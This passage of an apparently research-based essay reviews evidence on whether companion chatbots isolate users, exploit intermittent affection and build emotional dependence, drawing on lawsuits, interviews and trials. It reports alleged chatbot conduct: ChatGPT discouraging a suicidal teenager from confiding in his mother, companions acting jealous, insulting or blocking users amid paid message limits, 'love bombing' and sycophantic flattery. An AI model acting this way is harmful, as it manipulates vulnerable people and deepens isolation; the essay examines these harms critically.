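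The most serious messages of this kind appear in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant, not a companion. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had first used it for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that when he told ChatGPT he was close only to it and to his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen it all and was "still your friend".

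The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote about leaving a sign of his intentions where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

These are allegations, and the complaint includes a few messages selected from months of conversation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

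If the quotations are fair, they are much more serious than the concert exchange. They concern particular people, his mother and his brother, and they discourage him from confiding at a moment when confiding might have brought help. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts bears on what caused his death, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of isolation, because a message that praises a boy for hiding his distress can do the most harm when he is already hiding it. He lived with his family, so he was alone only in the sense that they did not know about his distress. A more responsibly designed chatbot, the second of Knox and colleagues' comparisons, would have told him each time to find his mother, though nobody can know whether he would have gone.

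Some companions do encourage users to see people. One user told her Replika that she was afraid of reaching college single and dying alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet "so many cool people, and you have me". Later, when she said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it replied, "You should talk to people. But until then, you always have me." A reviewer who read only that message would probably, and reasonably, approve of it because it supports her plan. But it also implies that she can put the plan off because she has the chatbot for company.

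### Time that used to go to friends

The same Replika user stopped joining calls with her friends and gave up video games. Chen and Hiniker report that in the weeks before her exam, she would finish studying, go to bed and text her companion until she fell asleep. Nothing in her account suggests that the companion had criticised her friends. Another participant went from chatting about two hours a day to chatting from waking until sleep. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* quotes a user of a different chatbot who wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends".

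Companion chatbots displace friends partly because they are easier. Friends are busy, live in other cities and have troubles of their own, while the chatbot answers at once. The woman with the jealous companion said that after a chat, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day", without having bothered anybody. Someone who feels that way has little reason to call a friend that evening, and the friend, who might have welcomed the call, doesn't learn that anything is wrong.

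Stigma also distances users from other people. One man's artist friends strongly opposed AI, so he lied to them about his companion and hated doing it. Another user said the worst part of the relationship was being unable to tell anyone, because people would think he was crazy. Victims of abuse also hide what happens at home, but these users feared their friends' reactions more than their companions'.

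The alleged withdrawal is much more severe in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind Character.AI. Megan Garcia filed the complaint in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, by suicide at 14. It alleges that within about two months of starting to use Character.AI, he became noticeably withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. This sequence is consistent with the chatbot displacing the rest of his life. It is also consistent with a depression that began at around the same time and made both being alone and using the chatbot more appealing, an explanation that a plaintiff has no reason to pursue.

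Randomised experiments can separate these explanations because they assign chatbot use at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They also became slightly less lonely, and this difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Some said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to ChatGPT.

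This is the best evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but almost none of it concerns romance. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of the participants. A chatbot can evidently reduce contact by answering a question that someone would otherwise have asked a colleague. The result may not apply to people attached to a companion, who could find losing it painful. In Chen and Hiniker's study, five of the seven participants who broke up with their companions returned to them, some because they felt lonely. Zhao and colleagues' volunteers also knew they were taking a break from AI, which may have prompted some to make plans with other people.

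In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. However, those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends, and people with a stronger desire for connection tended to see it that way. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for other people, so the study is reassuring about casual use but offers little evidence about someone who texts a companion until she falls asleep.

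An average can also hide an effect that only some people experience. In *Love, Actually?* (2026), Jiaming Jiang, George Loewenstein and three colleagues ran a randomised experiment on companion use and real-life romantic relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, investing in a relationship with a companion drew time and energy away from relationships with other people for some populations. This is evidence that companions, and not only general assistants, can displace human relationships, but not that they do so for users as a whole.

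### Users who were lonely already

Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell how a companion has affected someone's social life, because lonely people are more likely to want one. Chen and Hiniker's participants repeatedly gave loneliness as their reason for starting. One said, "I had no one to talk to and nothing going on." Another began after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends and no longer needed the distraction. A man who had come back to his companions after a year thought he would need them less if he had a partner or a busier social life. In all three accounts, how much the person used the chatbot depended on their social life.

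The opposite effect is possible at the same time. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. A lonely user could therefore feel better each evening but have fewer people to call by the end of the year. But not every user is a lonely person looking for comfort, as Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue, so prior loneliness can't explain every case of withdrawal.

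*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study of Replika, combined quasi-experiments on social media data with interviews with users. The researchers analysed the public Reddit activity of nearly 2,000 active users, and Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that use coincided with more signs of distress in their language. Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto said that companions make human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, and that "over time, people stop reaching out." That is a plausible reading of the interviews, but signs of distress in Reddit posts don't show whether users called or visited other people less often.

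Some users say that a chatbot made them better with people. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study reported learning communication skills and becoming clearer about what they wanted from a partner, though some participants also became less interested in finding one. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports a similar mixture in 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. Some described using a companion to rehearse difficult conversations, and others described using one in place of people. The posts can't show which is more common, because the researchers searched for terms connected with attachment, distress and overuse, and their instructions for extracting quotations prioritized loneliness and the replacement of human support.

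Often the user was already lonely, and the chatbot made it easier to stay that way. Whether that counts as harm depends on which of Knox and colleagues' comparisons one uses. Compared with having no companion chatbot, a user with few friends may have lost little. The same user may have lost more relative to a better design, because chatbots can be built to encourage people to connect with one another. PsyPost's *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* describes a simulator in which men first practised being open with a digital partner and then faced one programmed to show no romantic interest in them. Between stages, they discussed their negative thoughts with a human psychotherapist.

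## Unpredictable affection and reward

The dating simulator's uninterested partner withheld affection as part of an exercise. In some abusive relationships, one partner withholds affection and then gives it back without warning, which makes the other more attached. The claim that intermittent reward makes people more attached is based largely on research into how animals learn.

A continuous schedule rewards every instance of a behaviour, while an intermittent schedule rewards only some. Slot machines use a type of intermittent schedule called variable-ratio, in which the reward follows an unpredictable number of attempts. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, summarises the classic findings. Continuous reward teaches a behaviour quickly, but the behaviour also fades quickly once the rewards stop. Variable reward produces more frequent responses, which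 continue for much longer without reward. Psychologists call this persistence the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

### Why uncertain rewards are hard to give up

Suppose a woman texts a man who replies warmly one time in five, at random, and one day he loses interest for good. After ten texts with no warm reply, she still can't be sure that anything has changed, because under the old pattern the probability of such a run was 0.8^10, or about 11%. It would take 21 texts with no warm reply for that probability to fall below 1%. If he had replied warmly 99% of the time, the probability of even two texts in a row with no warm reply would have been only one in 10,000.

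If nothing has changed, the chance of seeing such a run is 11%. The probability that nothing has changed is a different figure, because it also depends on what she believed beforehand.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* gives a similar explanation, based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. After ten texts, the first woman has missed two warm replies and her friend has missed almost ten. The first woman would have to send 50 texts to miss as many. Other theories rely more on habit than inference. Someone who has often been rewarded after a run of failures has learned to carry on through frustration, or to treat the failures as a sign that a reward is coming.

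*Avian Emotions* calls the effect "ubiquitous" and reports it in many species, but most of the tests have been on animals, according to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*. Even for gambling, where the comparison seems obvious, *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites researchers who consider the evidence sparse. Unpredictability may also not be the whole cause. The experiments in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* varied the chance of reward on each trial while controlling how many rewards arrived in a given time, and found no effect on extinction. A lover who is rarely kind differs from a reliable one both in the chance of kindness on any occasion and in how much kindness they show over time.

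### Traumatic bonding

Dutton and Painter proposed the theory of traumatic bonding in 1981 and tested it in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993). The theory uses intermittent reward to explain why people can love those who abuse them. For the bond to form, one person must have much more power, so that the other feels increasingly helpless, and the abuse must alternate with kind or neutral treatment. Reyes describes a possible mechanism in the encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding*. The abuser punishes the victim severely and stops when she complies, so her compliance brings relief. Soon afterwards he showers her with affection, whatever she does.

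For the 1993 test, Dutton and Painter interviewed and gave questionnaires to 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. They measured the women's attachment to the former partner, trauma symptoms and self-esteem, and repeated the measurements six months later. By then, attachment had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at six months.

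The association is strong, but the 55% does not isolate the effect of intermittency. All the women had been abused and had left, so the study could not compare them with women whose partners were steadily kind or women who had stayed. In related work, the same researchers found that their measure of intermittency was unrelated to how predictable the abuse was. Intermittent abuse can be predictable, as when a man is vicious every Friday and tender every Saturday. The theory's main test therefore supports the idea that alternating cruelty and kindness binds people, but provides little evidence about whether unpredictability does.

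Reid, Haskell and colleagues (2013) later reviewed the research in *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding*. They found no widely accepted theory of how abusers bind their victims and no clear evidence of how many victims become bonded. They also thought the two questionnaires designed to measure these bonds had not been tested enough.

In *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) object that nearly all long-term abuse involves an imbalance of power, yet few victims seem to bond with their abusers. Their figure for how many do is weak evidence because it comes from FBI records of hostage-taking and sieges in the 1990s. About 8% of those cases showed any feature of Stockholm syndrome, the attachment of hostages to their captors. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe also object that the theory understates what the abuser does to create the victim's attachment.

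Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed 18 British women who had loved abusive partners but were financially independent of them and faced no threats for leaving. One woman could recall no moment of great happiness in 12 years of an earlier, non-abusive marriage but could list a hundred from the abusive relationship. Another, called Anna in the study, said that her partner gave her everything she wanted when she pulled away. Three had moved to other cities because they didn't trust themselves to stay away from their partners. These accounts suggest that a bond can form without captivity or financial dependence. They can't show that alternating treatment caused it, because the study included only women who were already attached.

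### A quarrel that used up the free messages

The closest parallel in a chatbot comes from Chen and Hiniker's interviews. A 23-year-old woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would get angry during arguments and block her, and that she then had to work to regain his affection. The app limited her free messages each day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more.

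She is the same participant whose companion promised to stay by her side when her parents objected to the concert. She was promised lasting loyalty, lost access to the character after a quarrel and then worked for a reconciliation, sometimes at a price. Of all the findings about chatbots, this one comes closest to the pattern in abusive relationships.

This still doesn't show intermittent reward. Chen and Hiniker quote only her description of the quarrels, and she doesn't say who usually started them. A long, happy conversation would also have used up her free messages. If her apologies always brought him back, she was on something close to a continuous schedule of reward. For the reward to be unpredictable, some apologies would have to fail for no reason she could see.

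The young woman whose character threatened suicide described a different cycle. Her companion would come home with imaginary earrings or shoes for her, but it also told her, "You look like an idiot." When she told it to stop making sexual remarks during an imaginary dinner, it apologised, then started again. Repeated apology and relapse would look like a tactic in a husband, but a chatbot may do this only because its persona's instructions are still in place and outweigh the user's complaint.

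Some users choose volatile characters. Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, has a category called "Yandere" for possessive, obsessive and violent relationships. A user who picks such a character has asked for drama, but not necessarily for a message limit that makes it expensive to continue.

### Notifications, games and failures of memory

Notifications can reward a user for checking the phone. If a companion's messages arrive at irregular times, a user who checks will usually find nothing and occasionally find a declaration of love. Rauh and colleagues left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded what it sent. They report that Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and that users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for switching notifications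 on. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought her companion's occasional messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she also took them as a sign that he needed her.

These notifications are plainly a design choice, but it is less clear that their timing is meant to be unpredictable. Sending dozens a day may work simply because there are so many.

The clearest case of deliberately random reward is in Linky, which has slot-machine mini-games and "gacha" draws, named after Japanese toy vending machines, in which users spend in-app currency on random cards of varying rarity. The prize is a card, however, not the character's affection. Other rewards are more predictable. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day, and all three track the "relationship" through levels that unlock features such as greater "intimacy".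 When users know how to reach the next level, the system works like a loyalty card. But Paradot sometimes raised the level suddenly without explanation, which a user could easily experience as luck.

Much of a chatbot's unpredictability is probably accidental. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same remark may get a dull reply one evening and a delightful one the next. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion told her about a good Hunan restaurant nearby, which she later found. He said he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had made this up, but for that moment she no longer felt lonely.

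The chatbots' memory is similarly uneven. The woman with the quarrelsome boyfriend was touched when he suddenly brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. Other users complain, in app store reviews that Rauh and colleagues collected, that their characters forget basic facts and need constant reminders. Users may value being remembered more when they can't count on it, but a provider is unlikely to make its product forgetful for that reason. It might have a reason to leave the free version forgetful if it sells a better memory. On Paradot, a tester clicked to see the "memories" the app had said it was creating and got an offer to upgrade.

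Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of a companion's harmful traits, including training data that contains the trait, optimisation for engagement, and commercial incentives. Any of these could make a companion volatile. An accidental schedule of rewards can form the same habit in a user as a deliberate one, so the cause matters mainly for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

### The constantly warm companion

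Most companion chatbots are available at any hour and affectionate nearly all the time, which is closer to continuous reward than to the unpredictable affection of a moody lover. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* attributes both intimacy and compulsive use to chatbots' "predictable and resolute positivity". Of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants, only four, all women, are reported as describing companions that were jealous, accusing or insulting, and those four also described affection.

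The numbers in the texting example strengthen this objection. If a companion is warm in 95% of its replies, the chance of ten cold replies in a row is about one in ten trillion, so a user would soon notice if the warmth stopped. The extinction effect also concerns what people do after rewards stop, and a chatbot's affection need not stop. If the character answers every message, a provider gains little from users who would persist through weeks of silence.

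Continuous reward should make a companion chatbot easy to take up and fairly easy to drop once users tire of it. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions about as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users in the long run. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because people also abandon apps that are expensive or dull.

The objection weakens the theory of traumatic bonding less than it weakens the slot-machine comparison, because the theory requires bad and good treatment to alternate but does not require the good treatment to be rare. The woman whose boyfriend blocked her may have felt relief each time he came back, however affectionate he was on other days. But the theory also requires a marked imbalance of power, which is hard to find here. He could not hurt her or take her money by force, and she could delete him. The provider had more power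 over her than the character did, since it set the message limit and the price.

On present evidence, intermittent reward is the weakest of the four parallels with coercive control. Experiments have tested whether manipulative farewells keep people chatting and whether giving up AI increases human contact. The farewell teasers withheld a reward only once, so they can't show the effect of an intermittent schedule. The best evidence for intermittent affection is one woman's account of her quarrels. Emotional dependence, the remaining pattern, can grow out of constant warmth, without any unpredictability. The parallel is stronger for the random games, but they are more like gambling than an abusive relationship.

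### Evidence that would settle the question

Investigators could use providers' logs to check whether a character's affection depends on payment. Suppose a free account allows 30 messages a day. On days when users send all 30, about a third of quarrels should begin in the last ten messages if their timing is random. If two-thirds began there, and quarrels with subscribers who have no limit were not clustered in this way, the limit and the quarrels would appear to be connected. Investigators could also check whether characters become warmer soon after a payment. A connection would not prove intent, because users may grow irritable as their messages run out. Investigators would also need the persona's instructions and the records of how the provider tuned the model.

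A chatbot's response to a user's absence needs a similar check. Anna's partner was kindest when she pulled away, and a chatbot could do the same, with messages that grow more loving the longer a user stays away and become less affectionate once the user returns. Outsiders could test this by running identical characters on many accounts for several months and randomly assigning absences and payments. The short walk-throughs by Rauh and colleagues could not reveal such a pattern.

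To learn whether unpredictable affection keeps people using a companion chatbot, researchers would have to vary how predictable the affection is. They could give one group of adult volunteers a companion that is always mildly warm, and another group a companion that is very warm at random and neutral otherwise, with the same total warmth. After a few weeks, both companions would become neutral, and the researchers would measure how long people kept coming back. Keeping the total equal would help separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of the amount of warmth. The experiment would not test traumatic bonding, which would require a companion that is sometimes cruel. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse such a study.

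## Building emotional dependence

Users can easily come to rely on a companion chatbot that is warm every night, although such consistent warmth fits the theory of intermittent reward poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. But heightened attachment is a looser category than dependence, and the estimate leaves out apps built for romance, where the share may be higher.

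### From first affection to habit

The bond often begins with affection the user has not earned. Knox and colleagues cite a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which accuses Replika of "love bombing" new users with declarations of love and need. Abusive partners reportedly do the same at the start of a relationship. An abuser's early devotion gives way to worse treatment, while a chatbot may keep expressing devotion for years, so its early affection must build dependence in a different way.

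In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such warmth. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adjusting a language model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

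In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. People with a warm chatbot felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

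Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting what they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is a statistical profile of people who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day and falls well short of a diagnosis. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more, as people do with a new friend.

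Disclosure depends more on the user's needs than on the chatbot's warmth. Warmth made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal information, because they were already fairly comfortable even with the cold versions. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one young person explained that no real person was there to judge them. Someone who has told a companion what nobody else knows may find it easier to return than to start again with a friend. But some evidence suggests that disclosure does not cause heavier use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had disclosed more at the start did not use the chatbot more intensively afterwards.

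Providers build memory into chatbots and sometimes charge for it, but in the British trial it made almost no difference to participants' attachment, even though they could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. This may be because four weeks of short conversations gave the chatbot little worth remembering. Memory may matter more when a user thinks about leaving. Namvarpour and colleagues describe users who copied old conversations into new accounts to keep a character going, and another who could have recreated a companion on a different service but felt it would not be the same companion.

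Agreement is the step most clearly connected with training on user approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, reports experiments in which people discussed a conflict with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who got the flattering model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the model's replies mentioned the other person less. Wanting to use a model again is not dependence, despite the paper's title, but a user who repeatedly hears that they are right has less reason to consult anyone else.

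Developers collect approval mostly from brief exchanges, when flattery and warmth appeal most. Knox and colleagues note that even carefully chosen ratings from professionals encourage flattery. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o, then its main model, after finding that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest how brief ratings could encourage warmth too, since their participants enjoyed a warm chatbot less later on than their first impressions had indicated. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was rising by about a point a year on a ten-point scale. Participants became most attached to the moderately warm version, which was also the closest to a typical 2025 model. The warmest version put people off, so a provider that wanted to maximise attachment would have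 to limit its chatbot's warmth.

Constant availability is a design choice, though few users would want a chatbot with limited hours. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked, while others talked to it at lunch or before bed. Such habits tend to last. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at first were more likely to be using it a year later, and by then also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

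*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and that people who used them this way reported lower wellbeing. Among users in general, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing. A provider can therefore acquire users who have few other people to turn to without isolating anyone.

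### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI measured emotional dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three ways of communicating with one of three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral and professional voice, or spoke to an expressive and emotionally engaging one. They talked about personal matters (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal ones (such as how history had shaped technology), or whatever they liked.

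The participants differed from typical companion users. Their average age was about 40, more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot, and they spent little more than the required five minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28. On a scale of 1 to 5, average emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were more dependent on it at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how dependent they had been at the start. They were also lonelier, socialised less and showed more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harmed other parts of their lives. The association was strongest for dependence. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result.

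In the trial's randomised comparisons, after adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were less dependent than those who typed, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. This advantage shrank or disappeared with heavier use. Personal conversations also led to less dependence than open-ended ones, though to slightly more loneliness. These results are somewhat unexpected because an expressive voice and intimate subjects might seem likely to produce dependence.

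Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot makes the result for voices hard to interpret. People talked to the engaging voice for about six minutes a day, while those who typed spent a little over four. If a voice encourages longer use and longer use encourages dependence, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the small overall falls in loneliness and socialising.

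Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by nearly 9 points out of 100. This seems to contradict the result for personal conversations, but the two trials made different comparisons. In the British trial, participants who didn't discuss their feelings discussed government policy, while many of the Americans' open-ended chats were probably personal anyway. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance also included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people can do without being distressed at losing the chatbot. The trials agree more closely on wellbeing. Four weeks with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

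A month may be too short for dependence to develop. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. During the experiment, some had spent at least ten minutes a day discussing social and emotional matters with a chatbot, and became more attached to it but not more dependent. A year later, people who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether to escape problems, find company, be entertained or get things done, tended to report more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for much more of this link than how often people used it, even for people whose original motive was practical.

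If this is right, a provider that watches only for long sessions will miss some at-risk users. But part of the link between emotional use and problematic use may come from the measure itself, because Suh and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. They also measured problematic use only at the end, so it is unclear how much of it was there before.

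### Teenagers who found it hard to stop

These trials included no teenagers. For their 2026 study of teenagers' overreliance, Namvarpour and colleagues started with almost 900,000 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them down to the 3,930 mentioned earlier. They used a language model to estimate from the text whether each writer was likely to be between 13 and 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but the model missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. The researchers then grouped 17,053 quotations by subject.

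About 44% of the posts mentioned downsides of reliance, such as guilt, stigma, lost study time or a loss of control. About 21% described its effects on relationships, wellbeing or the writer's sense of reality, and 15% were about updates, subscriptions and technical failures. Because of how the researchers selected the posts, these shares don't measure how many teenagers have such problems.

The individual accounts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, show what dependence can be like. One writer kept using the chatbot instead of studying for upcoming exams. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they had been thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A third had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. A fourth felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if this would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing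 it was not real.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports similar compulsive use and distress among teenagers on Character.AI. Posts like these rarely include the chatbot's side of the conversation, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot did to encourage the reliance. Attempts to classify relational risks, such as *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), may help fill this gap.

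In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18. Some of the writers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. A restriction meant to protect teenagers from dependence will, at least at first, be hardest on those who are already dependent.

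### When a provider changes or closes a companion

Replika's users had a similar experience in 2023, when the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature subscribers had paid for. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment, because the company imposed it on everyone. Some users described the change as the death of their companion. De Freitas, summarising later work with the same Reddit data, reports more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more longing for the old companion. Users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were the most likely to react this way.

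Surveys of Replika users suggest that the reaction was more than a customer's annoyance. Users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about, including a favourite app, car or game character, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. They also felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

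Even so, many ChatGPT users reacted strongly in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said the earlier model had been like a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o and called its successors "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), though the paper's title denies that the difference was in empathy. Some may have missed a familiar way of speaking more than any capacity for empathy. One writer in the teenage study wanted a character's usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation back.

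*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,400 posts from the campaign. Roughly 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and 11% concerned collective action. The campaign shows that people can become strongly attached to a general assistant, but its members' views are poor evidence of how most users felt.

Users of Soulmate, another companion app, could not campaign for the return of an earlier version because the whole product had closed. Research on such losses is scarce. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the GPT-4o campaign, notes that most of it concerns dedicated companion apps like Soulmate and discontinued social robots. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling after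 disruptions, and worse reactions where users lacked support with the transition.

All these cases are evidence of attachment and of how much power a provider holds over it. A provider can change a companion's character, erase its memory, raise its price or shut it down, without the chatbot sending a manipulative message. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, it gave attached users a reason to pay, whether or not it meant to. One writer in Namvarpour and colleagues' study kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform while waiting for access to return.

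Providers sometimes have good reasons to make such changes. An update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users into anger and impulsive decisions, and a company that never altered a companion for fear of upsetting people would leave such faults in place. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety problem, because users may fight to keep a model that ought to be withdrawn. Knox and colleagues suggest planning for a companion's end before launch, for instance with insurance that pays to keep the servers running, or a contract that obliges the company to publish its code. Neither would help if the companion's own behaviour were the problem, and users would then need notice and some support.

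### Relief from loneliness

The grief partly reflects what people had gained. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, four of them experiments. In one, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In another, people used a companion every day for a week, and it reduced their loneliness throughout. Participants had underestimated how much it would help.

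Another experiment compared a caring companion chatbot with an assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could perform only basic tasks. Whether users felt heard explained the reduction in loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This complicates any attempt to remove the features that create attachment, because the attentive replies that relieve loneliness also give users a reason to come back.

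De Freitas's later summary adds that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. That helps reconcile these experiments with the British trial, where people felt better just after talking to a warm chatbot but were no less lonely at the end of the month. How a chatbot compares with a human also depends on who the human is. In another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Late at night, however, a lonely person's realistic alternative to a chatbot is often YouTube rather than another person.

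Other reported benefits are more serious, but the evidence for them is weaker. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion app had better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students without it. One of the writers in the study of teenagers tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and came to understand their gender better.

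The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the evidence on companions is early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, dependence and less contact with other people, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Bengio and colleagues think the outcome depends on the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use, and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. The year-long studies published since give more reason for concern about sustained emotional use, but they can't establish cause either. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, the link between early use and later wellbeing was very small and was mediated by continued use and less time with other people.

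### Attachment and the freedom to leave

People grieve over healthy attachments too, so crying over GPT-4o does not show that someone is dependent on it. De Freitas describes one mark of attachment as a secure base, meaning that the relationship gives a person the confidence to go out and do other things. He admits that the evidence on AI companions is weakest for this mark. It still helps distinguish a valued attachment from a harmful one, because dependence narrows what a person feels able to do.

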